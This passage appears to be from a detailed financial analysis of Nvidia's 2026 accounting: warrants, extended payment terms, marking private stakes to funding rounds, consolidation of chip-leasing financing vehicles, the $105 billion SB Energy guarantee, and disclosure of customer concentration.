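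Later changes in the warrants' value go into other income. If the shares that Nvidia can buy for $4.8 billion rose in value to $7.2 billion, the warrants would be worth at least $2.4 billion. Only the warrants' initial value could count as revenue, so most of the gain would appear with Nvidia's other investment gains.

A cloud company that issues such a warrant to get chips adds the warrant's value to the cost of its equipment and spreads it over the years it uses the chips. If it issues the warrant because Nvidia agreed to rent its computing capacity, Nvidia is the customer, and the cloud company must deduct the warrant's value from its own revenue, as AMD does. A neocloud can be Nvidia's customer and its supplier at the same time, so the two companies might reach different conclusions about the same warrant, and both could have a reasonable case.

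### Time to pay

Nvidia also lets some customers pay later. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but for some large data-centre projects Nvidia gives investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, between 90 days and a year. These customers easily pass the collection test, and most could probably borrow the money elsewhere at similar rates.

A seller that waits for its money is also making a loan, and part of the price is really interest. ASC 606 requires the seller to separate the interest from revenue if it is significant. But the seller may skip this step if it expects, when it signs the contract, that no more than a year will pass between delivery and payment. On a $10 billion sale, with interest at 5% a year, the effect is as follows:

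| When the customer pays | Value of the payment on delivery ($ billion) | Revenue the seller may record ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | 9.88 | 10 |
| After one year | 9.52 | 10 |
| After two years | 9.07 | 9.07 |

If the customer has two years to pay, the seller records the remaining $0.93 billion as interest over that period. Nvidia's longest payment terms are one year, the same as the exemption's limit, which may simply be because a year is a natural limit.

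The exemption has little effect on Nvidia's total revenue. Customers owed the company $63.1 billion at the end of July. If a third of that was on one-year terms at 5% interest, about $1 billion of interest would be counted as revenue, or 0.6% of sales for the half-year.

Longer payment terms have a greater effect on when customers order. A company that would have waited until next year to buy chips can order them now and pay later, so Nvidia records the sale earlier. The amount customers owed Nvidia grew by 64% between January and July 2026, while quarterly revenue grew by 41%, from $68.1 billion to $96.2 billion. Customers may be taking longer to pay, but the same pattern would appear if Nvidia had shipped a larger share of its chips in the last weeks of the July quarter.

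## How stakes are valued and when a financing vehicle must be consolidated

A supplier that pays a fair price for a customer's shares initially records them at that price. The later accounting depends on whether the shares are listed and whether the supplier has significant influence over the customer. If the customer is a financing vehicle, it also depends on who runs the vehicle. Changes in the recorded value of Nvidia's stakes produced about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July 2026.

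### Three ways to carry a minority stake

ASC 321, FASB's standard on shares in other companies, covers stakes that do not give the investor significant influence. If the shares are listed, the investor records them at the market price at the end of each quarter. Any change in value since the previous quarter goes into profit, even if the investor has sold nothing. FASB clarified in 2022 that an investor's agreement not to sell for a while does not justify a discount. Nvidia must therefore value its $36.9 billion of locked-up shares at the full market price.

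Nvidia uses an alternative that ASC 321 allows for private shares. The investor carries the stake at cost, less any impairment (a write-down for lost value), and adjusts that figure up or down when it can observe the price of an identical or similar investment in the same company.

Under the equity method, which ASC 323 governs, the investor ignores share prices and adds its portion of the other company's profit or loss to the value of its stake. Suppose three investors each paid $1 billion for 10 million shares at $100, and the third has 25% of the votes:

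| What happens | Listed shares | Private shares | Equity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses $800 million in a year | Only what the share price does | No direct effect | $200 million loss |
| New investors pay $150 a share | Follows the market price | $500 million gain | Little or no gain |
| Investors lose confidence, but no shares change hands | – | No change unless the investor finds an impairment | No change unless the investor finds a lasting impairment |

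The last row has no entry for listed shares because their price changes every day, whatever the company does. A private company in trouble tends to avoid selling shares at a lower price for as long as it can. The investor has to check each quarter for signs of impairment, such as worsening results or doubts about the company's survival, but it makes that judgement itself. As a result, the recorded value of a private stake usually rises promptly but falls late.

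### How a funding round becomes profit

Suppose a supplier buys 10 million shares in a private cloud company at $100 each. A year later the company sells new shares at $150. Holders of the new shares will get their money back first if the company fails, and the supplier estimates that this right is worth $10 a share. It therefore values its old shares at $140, raises the stake's recorded value from $1 billion to $1.4 billion and records a $400 million gain, even if the cloud company is losing money faster than before.

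Nvidia says it makes such adjustments, using estimates of how volatile the shares are, how long it will take to sell them and what rights they carry. Two careful companies could therefore value the same shares differently.

ASC 321 does not bar the supplier from joining the round that sets the new price. The sale must be orderly, which roughly means that nobody was forced into it, and the new shares must be similar to the old ones. Suppose the supplier holds 10 million old shares carried at $100 each, and the new shares have the same rights. Outside investors would pay only $120 a share, but the supplier buys $500 million of new shares at $150. It gets 3.3 million shares that outsiders would value at $400 million, so it has overpaid by $100 million. But the $150 price also applies to its old shares, which gain $500 million instead of $200 million, adding $300 million to its reported profit.

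This works best when an investor already holds a large stake and makes a small new purchase. Strictly, the supplier should also deduct the $100 million from its chip revenue. The best protection is an investor in the same round who sells nothing to the company and did not already own shares in it.

Nvidia took part in an earlier OpenAI round of $6.6 billion, so the February 2026 round probably raised the value of its older shares. That older stake was almost certainly small beside the new one, so Nvidia had little to gain from raising its value by investing again. It would have more to gain if it made a modest investment in OpenAI's next round, at a higher price, while holding $30 billion of shares from this one.

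### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the six months to July 2026, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier, out of $141.4 billion of income before tax. About $12.5 billion came from listed shares it still held in July. Intel probably contributed the most. Private stakes contributed a net $7.4 billion. The remaining $3.9 billion or so presumably came mostly from shares Nvidia sold during the period.

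Nvidia could have influenced the prices of only its private stakes. Gains on those stakes were about 5% of pre-tax income, and it is very unlikely that all of them came from rounds that Nvidia helped to price.

Nvidia publishes a table that explains how its private holdings grew over the half-year:

| Private holdings | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value on 25 January 2026 | 22.3 |
| Net purchases | +31.0 |
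| Gains | +7.5 |
| Moved out, mainly to listed shares | −12.7 |
| Impairments and losses | −0.2 |
| Value on 26 July 2026 | 47.9 |

Purchases account for far more of the increase than gains do. The $12.7 billion that moved out was not a loss, and if it had stayed, the private holdings would have reached $60.6 billion.

The July total of $47.9 billion includes $9.1 billion of accumulated gains and $250 million of accumulated losses, which implies that Nvidia paid about $39 billion for the stakes it still holds. Four-fifths of the recorded value is therefore what Nvidia paid, mostly within the past year. The small losses are only weak evidence that the stakes are sound, since few of these companies have had time to fail. Whether the total is right depends much more on whether Nvidia paid fair prices than on how it marked the stakes up afterwards.

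Investment gains also made Nvidia's profit a poor guide to its business from one quarter to the next. The gains fell from $15.9 billion in the April quarter to $7.8 billion in the July quarter. Net income rose only 2%, to $59.7 billion, although operating income rose 19%. Adjusted profit, which excludes gains and losses on shares and a few smaller items, rose 18%, to $54.0 billion (NVIDIA, 2026).

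The adjusted figure excludes paper gains, which answers the charge that Nvidia inflates its profit by marking up its stakes in customers. But it also excludes losses on those stakes. In the $10 billion example, the supplier's adjusted profit would include the $7.5 billion it made on the chips but not the $10 billion it lost when the cloud company failed. A supplier could therefore finance a series of failing customers and report an adjusted profit on each.

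A general fall in AI shares would quickly reduce Nvidia's reported profit. A 10% drop in the value of its listed holdings would cost it $4.8 billion, about 7% of the July quarter's pre-tax income. The same drop in the true value of its private holdings might not affect reported profit until the next funding rounds.

### When votes do not show who is in control

A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding the other company's assets, debts, sales and costs to its own and leaving out any transactions between them. In the $10 billion example, if the supplier had to consolidate the cloud company, it could not report the $10 billion of revenue or the $7.5 billion of profit from the sale. The chips would return to its balance sheet at their cost of $2.5 billion, and it would earn revenue only as outside customers rented them.

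Control usually means owning more than half of the votes. That test works badly for financing vehicles, which companies set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. Contracts settle most of a vehicle's decisions in advance, so its votes may decide very little. Weaver's *Complex VIE Guidance Offers an Escape Clause for Private Companies* recounts that FASB wrote separate rules for such vehicles after Enron kept guaranteed borrowing off its balance sheet.

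Under ASC 810, FASB's consolidation standard, a vehicle is usually a variable interest entity (VIE) if its owners have put in too little money for it to finance itself without further support. According to the list reproduced in PwC's accounting guide, it can also be a VIE if its owners, as a group, lack any one of the power to direct the activities that matter most, the obligation to absorb expected losses or the right to whatever is left over. A fund often qualifies because its investors supply the money but cannot easily remove the manager.

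One party, called the primary beneficiary, must consolidate the VIE if it meets both halves of a test:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance.
- It must absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

The primary beneficiary need not own any shares. It could be a lender or a guarantor, for example (FASB 2015). BDO's *Control and Consolidation* advises companies to determine who has the power by working out the vehicle's purpose, its risks, how decisions are made and which of its activities matter most. Sometimes no party meets both parts of the test, and then no one consolidates the vehicle.

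FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) introduced this test. The previous test generally required whoever bore most of a vehicle's expected losses to consolidate it, and companies could avoid that by dividing up the losses. The current test is harder to avoid that way, but it lets a company bear most of a vehicle's losses without consolidating it, provided that another party really makes the decisions. This is convenient for a supplier that has plenty of cash and doesn't want its customers' debts on its own balance sheet.

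### Nvidia's stakes in infrastructure financiers

Nvidia uses the equity method for $3.3 billion of investments in infrastructure financiers. Some of these are variable interest entities, on which Nvidia could lose up to $4.7 billion, including money it has promised but not yet paid. It must therefore still owe at least $1.4 billion. Nvidia reports that it is not the primary beneficiary of any of these entities and consolidates none of them.

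Nvidia doesn't name the vehicles, explain how it reached that conclusion, or give their total assets and debts. ASC 810 calls for information on how a company made this judgement and how the vehicles are financed, but the investments are only 1% of Nvidia's assets, so it can argue that the details are immaterial. The $4.7 billion also covers only Nvidia's direct exposure to the vehicles, not the sales it would lose if they stopped buying chips.

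### The xAI chip-leasing vehicle

The best-documented financing vehicle that Nvidia has invested in buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (October 2025) described the plan. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the financing would consist of $7 billion to $8 billion of equity and up to $12 billion of debt, with Nvidia expected to supply up to $2 billion of the equity.

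In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, by Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by Valor Equity Partners. Nvidia had joined the fund as an "anchor Limited Partner". Limited partners supply money to a fund and normally leave its management to others. According to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the debt, the vehicle has $1.9 billion of equity and $3.5 billion of borrowing at 7.375%. It leases out the equipment for five years, and the tenant pays for tax, insurance and upkeep. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, guarantees the rent.

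SpaceX's prospectus (*S-1/A*) lists three Valor leases, with total payments of $20.2 billion, because Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. The second lease, for $6.6 billion, is probably the one on this equipment. If so, the rent covers the whole purchase price plus about $1.2 billion, a return of roughly 8% a year if payments are even, excluding any proceeds from reselling the chips. The vehicle's financial results therefore depend mainly on whether SpaceX pays the rent.

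Nvidia probably meets the half of the test about losses and benefits, because an "anchor" investor presumably holds a sizeable share, and even $500 million would be about a quarter of the equity.

Nvidia probably does not meet the part of the test that concerns power. While SpaceX pays its rent, it runs the equipment and few other decisions remain. The decisions that could matter come after a missed payment or at the end of the lease, when someone must choose whether to renegotiate, find another tenant or sell the chips. Valor manages the fund, so these choices should fall to Valor, within any limits the lenders have set.

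SpaceX's own accounts support the same conclusion. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reported that PwC, SpaceX's auditor, regarded the leases as loans secured on the GPUs because xAI's subsidiary had never really given up control of them. SpaceX therefore shows about $9 billion of debt to Valor. In substance, Nvidia has put money into a lender whose borrower is SpaceX, so Nvidia is unlikely to be the party that controls the vehicle. The debt is at least visible in one listed company's accounts, but SpaceX's description of the leases does not mention Nvidia, so shareholders cannot learn from it that Nvidia helped to finance the lessor.

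Any of three facts could reverse the conclusion. Nvidia might be able to remove Valor as manager on its own. According to EY, votes held by a fund's manager and its affiliates are not counted when deciding whether to remove the manager, so a large outside investor can have more say than its share of the money suggests. Nvidia might also have the right to decide what happens to the chips after a default. Lenders could well want this, since Nvidia knows better than anyone who else would rent them. Or Valor might be acting on Nvidia's behalf, though its long association with Elon Musk makes that hard to believe.

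Critics can fairly object that the test leaves out Nvidia's biggest benefit, its profit on chip sales. If $4 billion of the $5.4 billion went to Nvidia for chips, Nvidia earned about $3 billion in gross profit at its 75% margin, far more than it is likely to make as a limited partner. ASC 810 doesn't count this profit because a supplier that sells at a market price keeps it whether the vehicle later succeeds or fails. That is a sensible way to decide who controls a vehicle, but shareholders can't learn from a decision not to consolidate why the supplier invested.

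### The August 2026 financing platforms

On 10 August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced plans for "independent compute financing platforms" with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. Gillespie (2026) reports that they will use computing equipment as collateral for new debt. At the time of the announcement, the six firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, so there was no vehicle to consolidate yet.

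Fortune (2026) described the money as coming mostly from third parties, which would limit Nvidia's own risk and keep it off the balance sheet. Whether it stays off the balance sheet depends on the final contracts. Calling the vehicle "independent" does not affect whether Nvidia must consolidate it.

The published plan favours Nvidia's position on power, because the six firms would underwrite the deals and decide whom to lend to and on what terms. But Rigsby reports in *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* that Nvidia would introduce the customers and that borrowers would have to use designs it specifies, so that another operator could take over after a default. Nvidia also controls software updates and the release of newer chips, both of which strongly affect what old chips will earn.

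That influence probably isn't power in the sense of ASC 810. Nvidia's product decisions affect everyone who owns its chips, and they are Nvidia's activities, not the vehicle's. Helping to design a vehicle also does not by itself give a company power over it. The argument that Nvidia has power would be much stronger if it could reject borrowers or if any sale of the equipment needed its approval.

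Nvidia's exposure to losses is less clear. It told shareholders that, for part of some projects, it may choose to provide "limited residual-value support," a form of resale-value guarantee. In a vehicle with $2 billion of equity, a promise to cover $1 billion of losses would almost certainly count as significant. Nvidia is already a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, KKR's company in this field. Nvidia also advertised "usage-linked revenue" without explaining who would receive it. If Nvidia takes a share of the rent, it will have another interest in how the vehicles perform.

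To judge a platform, an outsider would need to know:

- who can accept or refuse a borrower;
- who controls the chips after a default, and whether Nvidia must help to place them elsewhere;
- how large Nvidia's support is compared with the vehicle's equity;
- whether Nvidia owns part of the vehicle or shares its income;
- who can replace the manager.

The managers may not have to consolidate the platforms either. Deloitte's *4.4 Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees* explains that a manager's fee doesn't count as an interest in the vehicle if the fee is in line with the work and the market, and the manager holds no other sizeable interest. A firm could then direct a vehicle worth tens of billions of dollars without consolidating it, and Nvidia could absorb some of the losses without directing the vehicle. Investors would still report what they had lent, and customers would generally report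 the rent they owed, but no company would report the whole vehicle.

Companies must keep reconsidering whether to consolidate a vehicle as circumstances change. If a cloud company defaulted and the lenders did not know how to run GPUs, they might ask Nvidia to take charge of the equipment and find new tenants. Nvidia could then gain the power over the vehicle that it had lacked, in addition to the losses it had already agreed to bear. If so, it would have to add the vehicle's debts to its balance sheet at a time when too few customers wanted to rent the chips.

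## Guarantees and other support for customers' data centres

A company that promises to cover a customer's rent or debt if the customer can't pay usually keeps that debt off its own balance sheet, but it must still report the promise. By the time Nvidia published its July 2026 10-Q, it had given guarantees of up to $108.5 billion, more than the $98.9 billion value of all its stakes in other companies. It had also agreed to rent or lease up to $56 billion of capacity, mostly meant for other companies to use.

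### How a guarantee appears in the accounts

Under ASC 460, FASB's standard on guarantees, a guarantor records a liability when it gives the guarantee, even if it thinks it will never have to pay. The liability is roughly the fee a bank would charge for the same promise, and it shrinks as the guarantor's risk falls. The guarantor normally also records expected credit losses separately.

The guarantor must explain in the notes to its financial statements what would require it to pay, how long the guarantee lasts and what collateral it holds. It must also disclose the most it could have to pay, even if payment is unlikely.

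Some guarantees fall under ASC 815, the accounting standard for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. A guarantee is exempt only if it does no more than reimburse a landlord or lender for payments the customer has missed. If the guarantor might have to pay for another reason, such as a cut in the customer's credit rating, the guarantee is a credit derivative, and the guarantor must re-estimate its fair value every quarter and include any change in value in its profit. Trouble at the customer can therefore reduce the guarantor's profit before the customer misses a payment. The notes to the accounts must also state the most the guarantor could have to pay.

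A supplier that gives a guarantee to win a sale must split the price between the goods and the guarantee. If it sells $10 billion of chips and the guarantee is worth $0.5 billion, it records $9.5 billion of chip revenue on delivery and earns the rest as its obligation under the guarantee declines.

### A $100 billion guarantee in numbers

Suppose a supplier guarantees up to $100 billion of a customer's rent for 20 years, and the customer has a 2% chance of defaulting each year. If it defaults, the landlord finds another tenant at a lower rent, and the supplier pays 30% of the $100 billion cap. The supplier's expected loss in the first year is $100 billion × 2% × 30%, or $0.6 billion.

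Over 20 years the chance of a default is 33%, because the customer has only a 67% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times) of getting through every year. The expected loss also depends on whether the cap falls as the customer pays its rent:

| $ billion | Cap stays at 100 | Cap falls by 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss over 20 years | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| The same in today's money, at 5% interest | 6.4 | 4.1 |
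| Loss if the customer defaults in year 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Maximum exposure in the notes | 100 | 100 |

With a falling cap, the supplier would record a liability of a little over $4 billion, because a bank would want some profit on top of the expected loss. Shareholders would see that figure on the balance sheet and the $100 billion maximum in the notes, but they would have to estimate the $30 billion cost of a default themselves.

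The liability also depends heavily on the supplier's own estimates. If the yearly chance of default were 5% instead of 2%, the liability would rise from $4.1 billion to $8.8 billion. Outsiders would struggle to prove either figure wrong if the customer is private and publishes no accounts.

### Why the risk is worse for a supplier

A chip supplier's guarantees, its stakes in its customers and its sales all depend on demand for AI computing. A fall in demand could therefore hurt all three at once, whereas an insurer that guarantees a thousand unrelated leases can expect a few defaults every year and set its fees accordingly.

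If defaults happen only in slumps, and one year in ten is a slump, the chance of default is 20% in a slump year and zero otherwise, which still averages 2%. The expected loss still averages $0.6 billion a year, but in a slump year it is $6 billion. The 30% loss also looks too low for a slump, because the landlord would be seeking a new tenant when few companies want more computing capacity. If the loss were 60%, the expected loss in a slump year would be $12 billion, and an actual default would cost $60 billion. The supplier would also be selling fewer chips that year, and its shares in its customers would be losing value.

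Fair value mostly leaves out this overlap, because it is the price an ordinary guarantor would charge, and an ordinary guarantor's main business would not shrink at the same time. The overlap would even slightly reduce the liability the guarantor records, because fair value takes account of the chance that the guarantor can't pay, which is higher if it is likely to be in trouble when the guarantee falls due.

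There is still a decent case for the supplier acting as guarantor. It knows who else wants capacity, and it earns a margin on the chips that a bank does not. At a 75% gross margin, the profit on $40 billion of extra chip sales would cover a $30 billion loss. But while chips are scarce, the supplier would make most of those sales without the guarantee.

### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia lists its support for customers' data centres separately from its ordinary commitments:

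| Arrangement | Maximum ($ billion) | When Nvidia would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy guarantees | 105.0 | The tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, defaults |
| AI cloud agreements | 36.0 | A cloud company does not sell its capacity to others |
| Leases meant for other companies | 20.0 | Nobody takes over the leases |
| Guarantees for AI clouds | 3.5 | A cloud company defaults on its data-centre lease |
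| Total | 164.5 | |

The total is about eight months of Nvidia's net income at the July quarter's pace. The sums fall due over many years, and Nvidia would pay little of them in good times.

The $3.5 billion covers the "land, power and shell" of data centres that cloud companies lease, meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building without the chips. Escrow accounts hold $712 million, which would presumably cover part of any default. Nvidia refers readers of this item to its note on derivatives, so it evidently treats at least some of these guarantees as credit derivatives.

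The SB Energy deal is 30 times larger. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank owns, will build and run a data centre in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it would support the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. SoftBank is also an investor in OpenAI. Nvidia has money in both OpenAI and SB Energy, and it guarantees OpenAI's payments to SB Energy.

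SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, and each of Nvidia's guarantees generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in fiscal 2029, so it has almost nothing at risk under them today. The amount guaranteed grows as phases open and falls over each 20-year lease. Nvidia pays only after "certain tenant defaults", and the guarantees cover only defined parts of the rent and power bills.

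The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* says the contract sets a guaranteed minimum value, made up of data-centre, power and transmission costs. According to the industry newsletter The State of AI, after a default Nvidia owes the difference between that value and what the landlord recovers from a new tenant or a sale. If another company took the site at a similar rent, Nvidia would owe close to nothing.

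That protection could fail when Nvidia needs it. If OpenAI became insolvent, the landlord would need another tenant that could use several gigawatts. Only a handful of companies are that big, and their finances are already stretched. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest cloud groups will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. However, sites with their own power supply are scarce and outlast several generations of chips. A loss of 30% seems a reasonable guess if OpenAI alone failed, but too optimistic if it failed because demand for AI had fallen.

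Each guarantee ends with its lease, or earlier if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI would earn that rating only if lenders trusted it, so Nvidia would be released early only once the risk was already small. Early-release terms like this are normal for such guarantees, and they mean that the expected loss for the years in which Nvidia remains exposed is higher than a 20-year average suggests.

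In return for the guarantee, Nvidia gets a site that will host only its AI systems, with limited exceptions. It mentions no cash fee. Because the guarantee is still worth money, ASC 460 requires Nvidia to record a value for it, with an offsetting entry. That entry would most naturally reduce chip revenue, because Nvidia gave the guarantee to win orders. But SB Energy owns the building, an OpenAI affiliate rents it, and a third company could end up buying the chips, so Nvidia has room to argue about which company's purchases the reduction should apply to, and when.

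The July balance sheet correctly includes nothing for these guarantees, because Nvidia signed them after the quarter ended. The 10-Q for the quarter ending in late October should be the first to show how Nvidia accounts for them. It could still show no liability if Nvidia concludes that the guarantees begin only when the leases do.

According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5% on the morning of 27 July after reports of a larger version, in which it might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio project. However, Morningstar, an investment research firm, argued in *Reported OpenAI Deal Raises Circular Deal Fears* (2026) that such support would let Nvidia sell more equipment.

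Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, contrasts the $250 billion with the $105 billion that Nvidia signed. The $105 billion covers just over half of the planned 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support the rest. At the same rate per gigawatt, the whole site would need almost $200 billion, so the reduction is smaller than it looks. Nvidia can decline the option, though, which would be valuable if OpenAI's finances weaken before the later phases.

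Other suppliers also support their customers' data centres. The Next Web's *Nvidia announced 750bn of AI deals* reports that Google agreed to cover lease payments at five data-centre sites for Anthropic, which helped Anthropic obtain what amounts to a $35 billion loan.

### Renting from its own customers

Nvidia has committed $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, including its open AI models and its software for self-driving vehicles. About $8 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. Nvidia reported adjusted operating expenses of $8.2 billion for the July quarter alone, so the bill is large but plausible for a company that trains models.

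Under the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent capacity on them. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity at any time and sell it to someone else at a higher price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. If certain conditions are met, Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue from those other customers.

The cloud company will sell its capacity elsewhere whenever other customers will pay more than Nvidia, so Nvidia will tend to end up with the capacity when they will pay less. Economically, Nvidia has sold a guarantee of the cloud company's rental income. For accounting purposes, it has agreed to buy a service, so the commitment generally stays off its balance sheet until the cloud company provides it.

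Suppose a supplier sells $10 billion of chips to a cloud company and promises to rent, over five years, up to $6 billion of the capacity that other customers don't. The supplier records $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of profit at once. If other customers rent all the capacity, the promise costs the supplier nothing. If none do, it pays $6 billion over five years and records this as an operating cost, so its reported sales don't fall.

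Nvidia's promise to rent is often meant mainly for lenders. Even if a bank doubts a young cloud company, it can lend against the rent Nvidia has agreed to pay, so the company can borrow to buy chips before it has any customers of its own. Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave has the same effect. The practice also makes demand harder to judge, because orders backed by Nvidia's promise to rent look just like orders backed by other companies' contracts.

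Any rent above the market rate should reduce chip revenue, but nobody knows at signing whether the agreed rent will look high three years later. If a supplier sold chips and then rented them back for most of their useful life, US lease rules would treat the sale as a loan, and the supplier could not record the revenue. Nvidia's agreements probably avoid this, because the cloud companies can take the capacity away.

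If the $824 million of warrants that Nvidia received in the July quarter were its fee for these promises, it charged about 2% of the $36 billion. That would be cheap insurance for the cloud companies, although Nvidia might also earn a share of revenue.

Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that it plans to reassign to other companies. The leases last about 15 years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. If no company takes them over, Nvidia must pay the rent and show the leases on its balance sheet. If Nvidia reassigns a lease but the landlord keeps the right to pursue it for unpaid rent, Nvidia becomes a guarantor and ASC 460 applies.

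The amounts due each year look manageable. Even if every AI cloud agreement came due in full, payments would peak at about $8 billion in fiscal 2029, compared with free cash flow of $70.0 billion in the six months to July. But in a slump Nvidia would also still have commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. Nvidia says it can cancel or adjust some of them. Almost all of the $279 billion falls due by January 2029, before most of the Ohio guarantees would take effect, so an early slump would make the supplier commitments a far greater burden than the customer guarantees.

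### How the rating agencies reacted

The $105 billion guarantee did not lead S&P or Moody's to lower Nvidia's credit rating. ПРАЙМ's *S&P Global подтвердило кредитный рейтинг Nvidia* (2026) reported that S&P confirmed Nvidia's AA rating, the third highest, on 18 August, the day after the announcement. Moody's kept its Aa1 rating, the second highest, with a positive outlook, according to EconoTimes' *Moody's Affirms NVIDIA Aa1 Rating* (2026).

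Both agencies became more cautious in November, for other reasons. On 18 November, after Huang resigned, Moody's kept the rating but cut the outlook to stable. It cited the lack of a formal succession plan and uncertainty about strategy and financial policy, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press in *穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026). Moody's also noted that Nvidia's growth strategy relies on its network of relationships in the AI industry. This was its closest reference to customer financing, and its concern was that Nvidia could lose those relationships rather than how much they cost.

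On 25 November, two days after Huang's return, S&P warned that it might downgrade Nvidia within 90 days. CNA's *S&P warns Nvidia's board may be compromised* (2026) reports that S&P expected to cut the rating by at most one notch unless investigations or new disclosures did further damage. *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch* (Faisal, 2026) lists S&P's concerns: the board's oversight of executives, the long tenure of some directors, the company's dependence on Huang, and export controls. Guarantees are not among them. Both agencies acted before Nvidia admitted its control failures on 4 December.

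The ratings are good evidence that Nvidia can pay its own debts despite the guarantees, but much weaker evidence that the guarantees are good deals. Nvidia could lose $30 billion on the Ohio site and still repay every lender, because shareholders would bear the loss.

Traders in Nvidia's debt were more worried than the agencies. Cailian Press reported that on 18 November, insuring the debt against default for five years cost 1.21% of the insured amount a year. That was about 0.2 percentage points cheaper than a week earlier, because traders thought Huang's departure might limit the company's borrowing. Under the usual assumption that lenders would lose 60% in a default, a price of 1.21% implies a chance of default of about 2% a year. That overstates the true risk, since sellers of the insurance want a profit. But the $100 billion example used the same 2%, and this figure is for Nvidia. OpenAI,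 which needed Nvidia's guarantee to lease the site on these terms, must be considerably riskier, so the guarantee is probably worth well over $4 billion.

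## What Nvidia must say about the customers it depends on

OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave are probably not Nvidia's related parties, so Nvidia does not have to report its sales to them in a related-party note. But other disclosure rules cover large customers whether or not the seller has invested in them. Accounting standards cover sales to major customers (ASC 280) and dependence that could suddenly hurt the company (ASC 275). The SEC's Regulation S-K covers trends that managers know about (Item 303) and risks (Item 105).

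### Customers above 10% of revenue

If a single customer provides 10% or more of a public company's revenue, ASC 280 requires the company to disclose that fact, the amount, and which of its segments made the sales. Companies under common control count as one customer, so SpaceX and xAI count together. The rule doesn't require the company to name the customer or say whether it owns a stake in that customer.

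Until November 2020, Item 101 of Regulation S-K required a company to name any customer that made up 10% or more of its revenue and whose loss would seriously harm it, and to describe "its relationship, if any," with that customer. The SEC replaced this with a general duty to describe any material dependence on certain customers. The old rule would probably have required Nvidia to name its largest buyers, but it would not have covered a company that only rents Nvidia's chips from a cloud provider.

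Nvidia's latest customer figures are from July, because it missed the deadline for its next quarterly report, as ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) recounts. The table combines them with figures from the 10-K and the April 10-Q:

| Period | Total revenue ($ billion) | Customers at 10% or more of revenue | Owed by customers at the end ($ billion) | Customers at 10% or more of that sum |
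|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 25 January 2026 | 215.9 | 22%, 14% | 38.5 | 25%, 18%, 13% |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | 81.6 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 40.7 | 30%, 18%, 16% |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | 96.2 | 16% | 63.1 | 22%, 14%, 13%, 11%, 10% |

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that PwC's audit of Nvidia's controls can no longer be relied on. This gives little reason to doubt these percentages, because they come from ordinary sales records rather than executives' statements about their relationships.

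Investors can work out from the percentages Nvidia reports that purchases by its largest customer in the April quarter fell by more than 40% in the July quarter, while Nvidia's total revenue rose 18%. That customer bought about $17 billion of products in the April quarter. It cannot be the one customer above 10% of revenue in the July quarter, because its half-year share would then have been 18%, and Nvidia reports no half-year share above 16%. Its July-quarter purchases were therefore below 10% of revenue, or less than $9.6 billion.

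Nvidia's sales by region suggest that a big American customer may have let a Taiwanese manufacturer buy its chips, rather than lost interest in them. All three of the large customers in the April quarter must have had their headquarters in the US, because customers in Taiwan, the next largest region, together bought only $12.0 billion, less than 15% of revenue. In the July quarter, sales to American companies fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, while sales to Taiwanese companies more than doubled to $27.0 billion. Taiwanese manufacturers build many of the world's AI servers. If one of them took over the American customer's purchases, Nvidia's reported dependence would have dropped from three customers with 54% of revenue to one with 16%, even though the chips went to the same data centres.

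### What customers owe

The last column of the table concerns credit risk, which falls under another standard, ASC 825. That standard requires a company to disclose when a few customers, or a group with similar weaknesses, account for a large share of the money it is owed. In July, Nvidia's five largest debtors owed it about $44 billion, or 70% of the total.

The customer with the largest debt to Nvidia owed about $13.9 billion. Only one customer bought more than $9.6 billion in the July quarter, and its purchases came to $15.4 billion. Either that customer had paid for only about a tenth of its purchases, or another customer owed more than it had bought in the whole quarter. Both possibilities are consistent with the longer payment terms that Nvidia offers investment-grade customers on large projects, so the largest debtors are probably not start-ups.

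Nvidia's receivables show little about circular deals, because a start-up that pays for its chips on delivery with cash from Nvidia's investment owes Nvidia nothing for them at the end of the quarter.

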